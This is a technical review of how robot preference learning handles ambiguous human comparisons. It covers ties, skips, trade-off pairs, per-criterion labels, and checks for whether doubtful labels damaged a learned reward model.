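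None of the selection scores distinguishes pairs whose differences a rater can't see from pairs between which the rater has no preference. If the learned reward were accurate, S-EPOA's gap would be small for every pair except an open drawer and a shut one. SENIOR would favour the two approaches because their directions differ, but would pass over a change in grip that leaves the gripper's path unchanged. CLARIFY learns from skips, which don't record whether the rater failed to see a difference or had no preference.

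Tests with scripted teachers can't show how much harm this does. These teachers judge only by returns, so in the simulations a difference is hard to see exactly when it matters little.

When people skip a pair, the designer could use the robot's measurements to help determine whether the clips are nearly the same or differ in a way the rater may have missed. If the positions and forces are nearly identical, the system can probably learn little from the pair. If the forces differ greatly, the designer can show the rater those forces and ask again before deciding that the difference doesn't matter.

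### Mixing easy and hard pairs

Another approach is to produce clips that look different but have similar predicted value, so the reward model predicts no strong preference between them. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains a small group of robots together, usually three. One maximises the learned reward. The others receive a bonus when a classifier can recognise which robot produced a given state, but only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first robot's. Raters then compare clips from different robots in the group.

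With a teacher that never erred, PB² performed about as well as QPA, a method that draws its queries from a single robot's recent behaviour. When the teacher answered at random on pairs whose returns were within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task and QPA about 400. Driss and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The advantage appeared only when answers on close pairs were unreliable, so this is better evidence that distinguishable pairs help than tests in which the teacher can answer everything. A group without the bonus, in which each robot followed its own reward model, did no better than QPA. However, comparing robots of similar predicted value could present people with more trade-offs, which this teacher can't represent.

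*DAPPER* trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares that policy with earlier ones. A second network learns from "can't decide" answers to estimate the probability $D$ that a person can decide between a pair. *DAPPER* then chooses an earlier policy with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$. A designer can change the mix of easy and hard pairs by adjusting $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, every earlier policy is equally likely to be chosen, while at $\alpha = 5$, one with $D = 1$ is about 148 times as likely as one with $D = 0$.

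The paper sets $\alpha = 0.001$, which makes the most decidable policy only 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the least decidable. Earlier policies were therefore chosen almost at random, and the benefit must have come mainly from how DAPPER trains new ones. The training reward for new policies gives a weight of 0.6 to being distinguishable from earlier policies and 0.4 to the learned preferences. In simulation, removing the distinguishability term more than tripled the number of queries needed when close pairs were hardest to judge. With an even higher threshold for telling policies apart, DAPPER failed too, because too few decidable pairs remained.

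A simpler method is to build a varied pool and then choose informative pairs from it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) includes trajectories from every round of a planner's search, because those from the final round may be too similar to compare. It then selects pairs by information gain. Random selection also keeps some variety and is hard to improve on by much. With a fixed budget and clip length, *LEMUR* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over random selection, and concluded that the amount of behaviour each query covers matters more.

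Work on language models suggests another way to use hard pairs: train on them later. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between the two responses' rating scores and uses a curriculum, which orders training from easy examples to hard ones. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also considers the difficulty of the prompt. For a robot, this could mean teaching the reward model that an open drawer is better than a closed one before training it on differences in grip force. But a curriculum only changes the order in which the model trains on labels, so raters still need to see the difficult pairs in a form they can judge.

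## What can be asked when each trajectory is better in a different way?

When each trajectory is better in a different way, the pair is hard to judge even if the clips show the differences clearly. Suppose two robot arms each carry a plate across a table, past a cup. The fast arm finishes in 4 seconds and passes 2 cm from the cup. The slow arm takes 10 seconds and stays 20 cm away. The rater easily sees both differences but still can't say which arm did better.

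A longer clip helps only if it shows something new, such as the cup falling over. Otherwise, the rater still has to weigh 6 seconds against 18 cm of clearance. An equal label means that the two differences matter equally, so each second is worth exactly 3 cm. A skip doesn't record that one arm was quicker and the other kept a safer distance, even though the rater knows both for certain. An interface can collect that knowledge by asking about speed and clearance separately.

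### Asking which feature mattered

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds a second question to each comparison. After choosing a trajectory, the rater says which feature was most responsible for the preference. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as speed. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the program has to learn the weights.

Let $w_i$ be the weight of feature $i$ and $d_i$ the size of the difference between the two trajectories on that feature. The model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

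$$P(\text{rater names } f) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f d_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i d_i}}$$

The constant $\beta$ describes how reliably people pick the right feature. After each query, the program uses both answers to update how plausible each candidate set of weights is.

Suppose the slow arm also moves more smoothly, and the designer has scaled the features so that every difference is 2. The program starts with four equally likely sets of weights. The table shows how their probabilities change when the rater prefers the slow arm and then names clearance as the reason, with $\beta = 1$ for both questions.

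| Weights for speed, clearance, smoothness | At first | After "the slow arm is better" | After "because of clearance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 25% | 44% | 96% |
| 1, 0, 2 | 25% | 44% | 2% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 2, 0, 1 | 25% | 6% | under 1% |

The comparison can't separate a rater who cares about the cup from one who likes smooth motion. The feature answer separates them almost completely.

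If the arms differ only in speed and clearance, however, the feature question adds much less. The formula then gives

$$P(\text{rater names clearance}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2w_{\text{clearance}} - 2w_{\text{speed}})}}$$

which is also the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the slow arm. The rater is in effect answering the same question twice, and someone who can't choose an arm will probably be unable to name the decisive feature either. The formula is more useful on a pair with an obvious winner. If one arm is both faster and further from the cup, the comparison reveals little about the weights, but asking which advantage mattered more still compares speed with clearance.

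Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. Ten students answered 20 queries of each type and then watched cars trained on the two sets of answers. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of queries, but the feature method received up to twice as many answers, so the result doesn't show whether feature questions are the better use of a rater's time.

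In a pilot with a few people, participants answered comparisons more reliably when a feature question followed. The fitted rationality constant rose from 1.6 to 5.65. At a return gap of 0.5, that corresponds to an increase from 69% to 94% correct answers. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but the program also chose pairs that differed in fewer features, which may be easier to compare.

Raters could answer "I don't know" to the feature question, in which case the program used only their comparison. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability the program assigned to those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program also tried to predict such answers while choosing queries, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect the drop was caused by volume removal, the selection rule that Bıyık and colleagues later criticised for choosing indistinguishable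 pairs.

### Features that the rater doesn't mention

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for a preference on each feature as well as an overall one, and train on a weighted average of the two losses. They also ask which features were important and treat the rest as irrelevant. They then create extra training pairs by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the label.

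This inference can be wrong when the trajectories involve a trade-off. Suppose the rater prefers a slow arm that keeps clear of the cup to a fast one that passes close, and mentions only clearance. Swapping the speeds produces a new pair, in which an arm that is fast and keeps clear beats one that is slow and passes close. The new label is correct, but it counts in favour of speed exactly as much as the original counts against it. A speed weight of zero therefore fits the two labels best, even though the rater may care a good deal about speed and just care more about the cup.

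Peng and colleagues tested their method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, and found that the additional questions did not significantly increase people's effort. A version for comparing robot trajectories would need to distinguish "speed didn't matter" from "speed mattered less".

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses stated reasons such as "avoids collisions" to steer the reward model towards relevant features. The paper reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of earlier methods when misleading patterns in the training data change. A reason for choosing the slow arm could similarly stop the model from rewarding slowness itself, but the rater would still have to choose an arm first.

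### Showing the features to raters

Raters can only weigh features they notice. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. All of them put either safety or efficiency first, the two criteria that conflict in the cup example. They also had trouble forming consistent criteria, missed details such as a minor collision, and lost concentration.

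Lyu and colleagues built a labelling interface to address these problems. It calculates 11 features, including distance, path length, contact force and power use. Buttons under the videos jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. For each trajectory, a chart shows the feature furthest from the dataset average. The program starts with pairs that cover different kinds of behaviour, to help raters form criteria. It then chooses pairs based partly on how similar the trajectories are and how much raters disagree. It periodically repeats an earlier pair and shows a message that either praises the rater's care or suggests a break.

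In a study with 42 people, half used this interface and half used plain side-by-side videos with a progress bar. Each person judged 105 pairs plus 10 repeats.

| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs given the same answer | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Confidence in the labels (1–7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in confidence and effort were not. If a rater chooses the same clip of a pair with probability $p$ on each viewing and never calls a tie, two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Under that assumption, the improvement in consistency corresponds to a rise in $p$ from about 88% to 94%. The more consistent answers took raters 39% more time.

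Of the 21 people with the plain interface, 18 overlooked power use, 14 overlooked contact force and 7 overlooked speed. Their confidence was still close to the other group's, so a confidence rating would not have shown that a rater had missed a feature.

The study changed the charts, the order of the pairs and the feedback messages together, so it doesn't show which of these changes improved consistency. Lyu and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the labels. Consistency alone is weak evidence that labels are good, because a rater who always picks the faster arm and never looks at the cup would be perfectly consistent.

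For the cup pair, a distance chart would make the near miss harder to overlook, but it wouldn't show how many seconds the extra clearance is worth. The choice of chart might also influence the answer, because an unusual path length stands out statistically whether or not it matters to anyone.

### Letting raters name the criteria

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the overall question with a question about each of several criteria, which raters can write in their own words. Raters watch two complete trajectories and say which is better on each criterion. For the cup pair, the rater can firmly pick the fast arm on "speed" and the slow arm on "safety" without having to compromise between them.

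A single reward model takes the trajectory and the name of a criterion $k$ as input, and returns a score $r_k$. If $w$ is the better trajectory on that criterion and $l$ the worse one, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the criteria:

$$L = -\sum_k \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(w)-r_k(l))}}$$

The preferred trajectory can differ by criterion. At the start of training, when the scores are equal, the speed answer raises the fast arm's speed score, and the safety answer raises the slow arm's safety score. With a single reward, these two answers would cancel out. Because the model takes the criterion as text, it can also learn that "fast" and "speed" have similar meanings.

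In a task where a robot moved toast to a plate, 295 pairs yielded over 1,477 answers, about five per pair. Raters used 41 labels, which Torne and colleagues grouped into six topics. One robot might use its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. Each answer took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, because raters could answer several questions after one viewing. Collecting five answers for a pair would still take about 2.7 times as long as collecting one overall preference.

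Raters could also call two trajectories equivalent on a criterion such as speed, but the method discards those answers.

### From separate scores to robot behaviour

Torne and colleagues score each trajectory separately on every criterion, in standard deviations from the average, instead of combining the criteria into one reward. They train the policy to imitate each trajectory given its scores as input, so it learns to produce both fast, less safe runs and slower, safer ones. At test time, the user requests a set of scores, for example 1 for speed and 2 for safety.

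The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a real arm. The table shows average success.

| Task | Separate criteria | Overall preference, same number of pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Imitation with successful runs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
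| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

For the third column of results, raters judged enough pairs to roughly match the number of labels, except on the shorts, where this would have cost too much. A larger number of labels therefore doesn't explain the advantage. The cube task favours separate criteria by design, since the user has to specify one of three bowls and can't do that with an overall preference. Without that task, separate criteria still average 73%, compared with about 40% for the best alternative.

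Raters may not need to invent the criteria themselves. They did so for the toast task, but the researchers chose the criteria in advance for the table and cube tasks, and the method also did well there.

Separate scores may also let the robot avoid the trade-off. In a simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but its training data included fast runs only to the left peg and slow runs to the right one. The policy trained on separate criteria combined the speed of the former with the target of the latter, and took 35% less time than the better of the policies trained on overall preferences. Similarly, a robot that has seen fast motions near the cup and slow motions further away might learn to move fast and keep clear of the cup. This can work only if such a motion is physically possible, and Torne and colleagues list choosing suitable target scores as an open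 problem.

They also argue that merging scores into one reward makes it easier for a policy to exploit errors in those scores. Their evidence is indirect. A baseline that averaged the scores succeeded on 18% of attempts at a simulated sorting task, compared with 84% for the full method, but the baseline also trained its policy differently.

### Asking about one neglected feature

*Asking Smarter Questions* covers the case where a robot has already learned something from demonstrations. A person who shows an arm how to carry a plate may attend to speed and forget about the cup. The program sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts from scratch on the poorly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This steers its queries towards the features that the demonstrations neglected.

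Each query comes with an explanation, such as a request to focus on the distance to the cup. The rationality constant, which this method sets for each query, also varies by feature. With $x_i$ for the amount of feature $i$ in a trajectory, the probability of preferring the first one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \beta_i w_i (x_{i,1}-x_{i,2})}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is zero if the program models the rater as ignoring feature $i$. With $\beta = 0$ for speed, the cup pair is no longer a trade-off, and a rater who follows the instruction picks the slow arm.

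A rater who doesn't follow it can lead the program to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to clearance weights of +1 and −1, and the fast arm scores 2 lower on clearance. If the rater picks the fast arm to save time, the program can't attribute the choice to speed, so it assigns 88% probability to the rater wanting the arm close to the cup.

In simulation, resetting the program's beliefs raised reward after five queries by an average of 13% over standard active learning. Adding explanations helped at first, but performance later declined when only one feature needed attention. The simulated people answered only about that feature, so their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. The method also limits the overall size of the weights to 1. Once the weight on clearance reaches 0.9, no other weight can exceed 0.44, and the arm may become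 needlessly slow.

Twelve people then tested the method on a simulated arm carrying coffee. Both the reset and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally. The researchers had told participants the robot's goals, so the study tests how well people communicate a given goal rather than how they settle a trade-off of their own. The researchers also gave the program the correct list of neglected features.

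### Does this only move the trade-off?

Separate answers about speed and clearance don't determine which arm is better overall. Someone still has to decide how much clearance to give up for each second saved before a robot can act. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang and Xiong, 2026), the best policy can change sharply with the weights placed on the objectives, depending on how strongly those objectives conflict.

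Giving every criterion the same weight is still a decision about how to trade them off. Suppose 95% of raters pick the fast arm on speed, but only 73% pick the slow arm on clearance because the camera angle makes distance hard to judge. The Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 2.9 for speed and 1.0 for clearance. An equally weighted sum favours the fast arm by 1.9 points, merely because speed was easier to judge. Rescaling the scores by their standard deviation doesn't solve this, since the result then depends on how much the other trajectories vary.

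Even so, moving the trade-off to the weights makes it easier to see and adjust. With an equal label, the neural network learns a rate of 3 cm per second that nobody chose and few people would notice. With separate scores, a designer can see that the slow arm wins only if clearance counts more than 2.9 times as much as speed, and can change the weights without collecting new labels. A designer can also set a firm limit, such as never passing within 10 cm of a cup, and ask for the fastest motion that meets it.

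The choice doesn't have to be final either. *TREX* (2026) contrasts methods that merge the objectives to train one policy with methods that learn a range of policies for different trade-offs. *AMOR* (2025) trains one policy for animated characters and gives it the objective weights as an input. With such a system, a user could adjust the weights and watch the result, which may be easier than judging 6 seconds against 18 cm in the abstract.

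Sometimes nobody knows the right weights in advance. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) points out that they often vary with the task and the user. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers them from overall comparisons, so people must again judge which trajectory is better overall, but the program has only a few weights to learn. With two criteria, every answer gives information about the same ratio, so inconsistent answers can average out much faster than in a full reward model. The method can also show two groups of trajectories, each produced with its own weights, to make the difference in style clearer.

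Weighting criteria doesn't work when a judgement can't be divided into separate criteria. Passing 2 cm from a cup may be harmless for a slow arm and dangerous for a fast one, yet a weighted sum gives the same value to passing 18 cm farther away in both cases. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences can't be broken down into features. A designer can find such cases by keeping some overall comparisons and checking whether the weighted scores predict them. If the predictions are wrong mainly for fast arms near cups, the designer could add a criterion for speed near the cup.

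## How can one check whether ambiguous answers damaged a reward model?

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of drawer clips, and the robot trained on the answers learns to jam its gripper against the drawer. Sixty pairs are clear, and the rater judges them all correctly. The other 40 are ambiguous: ten near-identical pairs, ten equal-value pairs, ten trade-offs and ten pairs with unclear clips. How much an investigator can find out afterwards depends on which answers the interface let the rater give.

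| Buttons besides "left" and "right" | Stored for the 40 ambiguous pairs | What the log shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 guesses | Nothing that sets them apart from clear answers | Which answers were guesses |
| "Equally good" | 40 ties | Which pairs the rater couldn't rank | Which 20 ties are unfounded |
| "Skip" | No labels | The same 40 pairs, if the system keeps them | Which 20 pairs deserved a tie |
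| Both, used as intended | 20 ties, 20 skips | Which pairs seemed equal and which the rater couldn't compare | Why each pair seemed equal or impossible to compare |

The unfounded ties are those on trade-offs and unclear clips.

Even a complete log doesn't prove that ambiguous answers caused the jam. The reward model may have had too few training examples, or it may have overfitted, meaning it memorised the training answers and learned little that applies to new clips. The policy may also have found behaviour that an otherwise accurate reward model scores too highly.

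### Asking the same question again

If the rater had to choose and guessed at random on the 40 ambiguous pairs, a second viewing of all 100 pairs would produce about 80 matching answers, from the 60 clear pairs and half of the ambiguous ones. Lyu and colleagues found a similar figure, 79%, with their plain interface. But a rater who picks the same clip 89% of the time on every pair would also match on about 80%. Showing each pair four times helps to distinguish the two kinds of rater. Random guessing on 40 pairs would produce about 15 two-two splits, while an 11% slip rate on all 100 would produce only about six.

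A few repeats per person are not enough to measure how carefully each participant answers. Each participant in Lyu and colleagues' study repeated ten pairs, so chance alone would give the individual scores a standard deviation of about 0.13. The observed standard deviation for the plain interface was 0.15, so most of the spread could be due to chance rather than differences in care.

Showing the pairs to other raters as well narrows down the explanation.

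| Same rater, second viewing | Other raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Agree | A clear pair, or a mistake that everyone makes |
| Same answer | Disagree | People want different things |
| Different answer | Split | A guess |
| Different answer | Agree | A slip by this rater |

A shared bias is hard to detect by asking raters about the same pairs again. Raters who pick the faster arm 70% of the time on unclear pairs would repeat 58% of those answers, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. Sorting the answers by arm speed would show the bias more directly.

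If the raters are no longer available, an investigator can search the old log for nearly identical clips. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) did this with scores that 50 people gave in real time while watching three games. The same person gave very different scores to almost identical stretches of behaviour. Late reactions or changing standards could also cause these differences, and they may matter less when the rater sees both clips together.

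An annotator can disagree with a written reward function without being inconsistent. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) had one person compare 1,064 pairs of simulated drone flights. The annotator answered "I can't tell" on 64 and called 76 ties. On the rest, the answers matched a handwritten reward only 60.7% of the time, although the same person had written that reward. If guessing alone explained the mismatch, the annotator would have guessed on 79% of those pairs, despite having two buttons for undecided cases. Merk and colleagues conclude that the handwritten reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. A policy trained on the human answers flew the loops on a real drone, which supports this conclusion, but the amount of guessing is unknown because there was only one annotator and no reported repeat comparisons.

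### Accuracy on easy and hard pairs

In the forced-choice version of the example, even a perfect reward model would match only about 80% of new answers, because it would match only half of the guesses. A model that was wrong on a fifth of the clear pairs would match about 68%. An investigator who doesn't know how many answers are guesses can't interpret either figure without splitting the test pairs by difficulty. The split should be based on repeated human answers or the robot's measurements, because sorting pairs by the reward model's predicted reward gaps would put its confident mistakes among the easy pairs.

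Accuracy on clear pairs then helps to separate the possible causes.

| Main problem | Clear pairs from training | New clear pairs | Clear pairs from the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Accurate | Inaccurate until the model has more answers | Inaccurate |
| Overfitting | Accurate | Inaccurate until the network is smaller or training shorter | Inaccurate |
| Harmful guesses | Sometimes inaccurate | Inaccurate until someone corrects or removes the guesses | Inaccurate |
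| Exploited errors | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |

The first two problems often occur together, since a neural network can easily memorise 100 answers. Training on 25, 50 and 100 answers shows whether accuracy is still rising. If accuracy has levelled off except on clips near the handle, more pairs of the same kind probably won't help, particularly if raters skip those clips.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show how much an overall score can hide. They tested Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores video, on a simulated robot told to open the middle drawer. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each type of failure is. Wrong-drawer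 attempts made up about 17% of failures, so

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Most of the other failures made little progress, and Robometer recognised them easily.

Lower accuracy on harder tasks isn't enough to identify the cause. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human rankings of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing objects but only 52–62% on tool use. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attribute this to a shortage of failed and unsafe behaviour in the training data, and report that showing one of the models videos of failures improved its agreement with people.

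Pairs with similar scores could also explain part of the drop. Tian and colleagues counted every difference in the evaluators' 0–100 scores as a preference, so a gap of 1 point counted as much as a gap of 100. If tool-use attempts received similar scores more often, the human rankings of those attempts would be less reliable. Repeating the ratings, or measuring accuracy separately on pairs with large score differences, would test this.

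### Gaps on tied and skipped pairs

When the interface has both buttons, the investigator can keep five of the 20 ties out of training. If the reward model then predicts gaps near zero on the other 15 but around 3 on these five, it has memorised the ties or had too few of them. If it predicts gaps near zero on all 20, it has learned the equality, which may still be wrong. The investigator therefore needs to check the tied pairs again with another camera angle or a force reading. If either shows that one grasp succeeded and the other failed, the tie label was wrong and taught the model a false equality.

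Skipped pairs have no label to check, but several reward models trained from different starting weights can still score them. If one model predicts a reward gap of 4 and another predicts −4, the training answers don't determine which clip is better. If all of them predict a gap near zero, they predict that a person would be undecided. The information-gain rule that Zhou and Biyik used relies on the same distinction. If all the models predict a gap of 4, they may have generalised correctly or they may share an error, and only a new answer based on a better view of the clips can settle which.

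### Accurate reward models and failed robots

A robot can fail even when every label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 pairs that a program labelled using the true reward. On a task where an arm had to reach a target, the reward model ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold its arm and spin, because fast joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data.

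Tien and colleagues scored both robots with the learned reward to check that the policy training was not at fault. The spinning robot scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the training had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly. If the successful robot had scored higher, the training would have failed to find better behaviour that the reward model already scored above spinning.

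Imperfect labels made these failures worse. When a teacher either made random errors on close pairs or skipped pairs with low returns, the robots did far worse than with perfect labels, even though test accuracy was at least as high. The reward functions learned from imperfect labels were closer to the true reward on the training clips than those learned from perfect labels, but further from it on the states that the robots visited after training.

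The skipping teacher used the same rule that had worked well in *B-Pref*. The results may have differed because robots in *B-Pref* kept producing new pairs during training, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed dataset, in which later answers could not fill the gaps.

Ambiguous answers and exploited errors can therefore both contribute to the same failure. The first test is to collect new comparisons of clips from the final policy, since a reward model may be accurate everywhere except in the states the robot now visits. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies this problem in models that judge task success, where the states to be judged change as the policy learns. An investigator should repeat the test as the robot improves.

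As a control, Luo and colleagues also trained robots using the simulator's record of task completion as the reward. After training with Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. With the completion record, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a real arm, the robots trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for the control. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the extra failures.

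One can predict this result from scores for the initial policy's attempts alone, although Luo and colleagues did so here only after training. If a policy must stay close to its starting behaviour, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32, so by this rule wrong-drawer attempts should become more common. The rule was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven of the studies they made the prediction before training. Each check used 120 to 512 attempts, while a training run used 5,040.

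This check can reveal an error that a policy will exploit, but not its source. Luo and colleagues suspect that Robometer identifies the task but not the object named in the instruction. They recommend training it on more failures of this kind. Their results are not evidence about undecided raters.

### Retraining with different labels

The most direct test is to change the doubtful labels and train again. For the forced-choice log, once repeated viewings have identified the guesses, the investigator could compare four training sets:

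| Training set | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All 100 original answers | The starting point |
| The 60 clear answers | Whether removing the guesses helps |
| 60 answers chosen at random | Whether any change comes merely from having fewer answers |
| All 100 pairs, with new answers for the doubtful 40 | Whether those pairs matter once someone can judge them |

If the clear answers do better than both the original 100 and the random 60, the guesses were harmful. If the fourth set does best, the pairs were useful but their labels were wrong. If the clear answers alone do poorly, the doubtful pairs may have covered behaviour that the other pairs don't show. Missing pairs had that effect in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Each version needs several training runs, because robots trained on identical labels can differ widely.

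Influence functions estimate how removing a label would change the error on a trusted set of answers, without retraining the model for each label. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to detect biased labels in tests on language-model data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that an approximation that needs less computation was better at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

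The trusted answers must come from better information or different raters. If the people who favour the fast arm also supply the trusted answers, their biased labels will look helpful. Flagging labels to which the reward model assigns low probability has a similar weakness, since Li and colleagues found that such a filter can miss errors tied to features of the clips.

### A crowd compared with a scripted teacher

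Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested whether labels from people and from a scripted teacher produce similar robots in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They used a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. In each of ten feedback rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, choosing one clip, "equal" or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, and the researchers discarded a pair if that answer was "cannot tell". Each reward update used 100 of the remaining pairs.

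The first round used the same 200 pairs for all three tasks because the robot had not yet learned any of them. The table gives returns relative to those of a robot trained on the true reward, which scores 1.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels that matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Return after one round, crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Return after one round, scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
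| Return before the last round, crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Return before the last round, scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Return after the last round, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Return after the last round, scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Running had the fewest matching labels but the smallest difference in return after one round, so similar performance did not require strong agreement with the scripted teacher. The 58% match rate also understates agreement, because the scripted teacher never called a tie and every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. If 20% of the crowd's labels were ties, the crowd and the scripted teacher would have matched on about 73% of the rest.

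Agreement within the crowd was no better a guide. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the crowd-trained robots fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues also retrained on first-round pairs selected by how strongly people agreed.

| 100 pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
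| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training only on pairs the crowd disagreed on gave the worst results, but removing those pairs didn't help overall. The random set did better than the highest-agreement set on standing and walking, perhaps because it covered more varied behaviour. With only 173 usable pairs, the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement sets shared 27, so the test understates the difference between clear and disputed pairs.

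### When is it fair to blame the raters?

Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd-trained robots fell behind because people could no longer guide behaviour that was already close to the target, but there are two reasons in their own data to doubt this. The largest final gap was on standing, where crowd labels had matched scripted labels slightly more often in the last rounds. Training also continued for 310,000 steps after the last answers, so the policies had plenty of time to exploit errors in a reward model that was no longer being updated.

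The scoring also favoured the scripted teacher, because it used the reward that had produced the scripted labels. The crowd-trained walker ran, with both feet off the ground at times. People may have liked that behaviour, or the reward model may have learned the wrong preference from their answers. New human comparisons of the final robots would help show which.

In other tests, human labels often perform nearly as well as scripted ones. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) found crowd labels competitive in most of its environments. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average performance over seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on a walking task. A drop this large is a reason to run the checks on that task's labels, but it doesn't show that the raters were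 confused.

No published study appears to have traced a robot's failure back to individual ambiguous answers and then repaired it by replacing them. *Goodhart in the Planner* comes closest, but its restored labels came from the true ranking rather than from people with a better view. Some failures would escape every check based on human answers. If no camera shows how hard the gripper squeezes the handle, raters can agree with one another, give the same answers when asked again and match the reward model perfectly while the robot damages the drawer. Finding that error requires a force sensor or an inspection of the handle.
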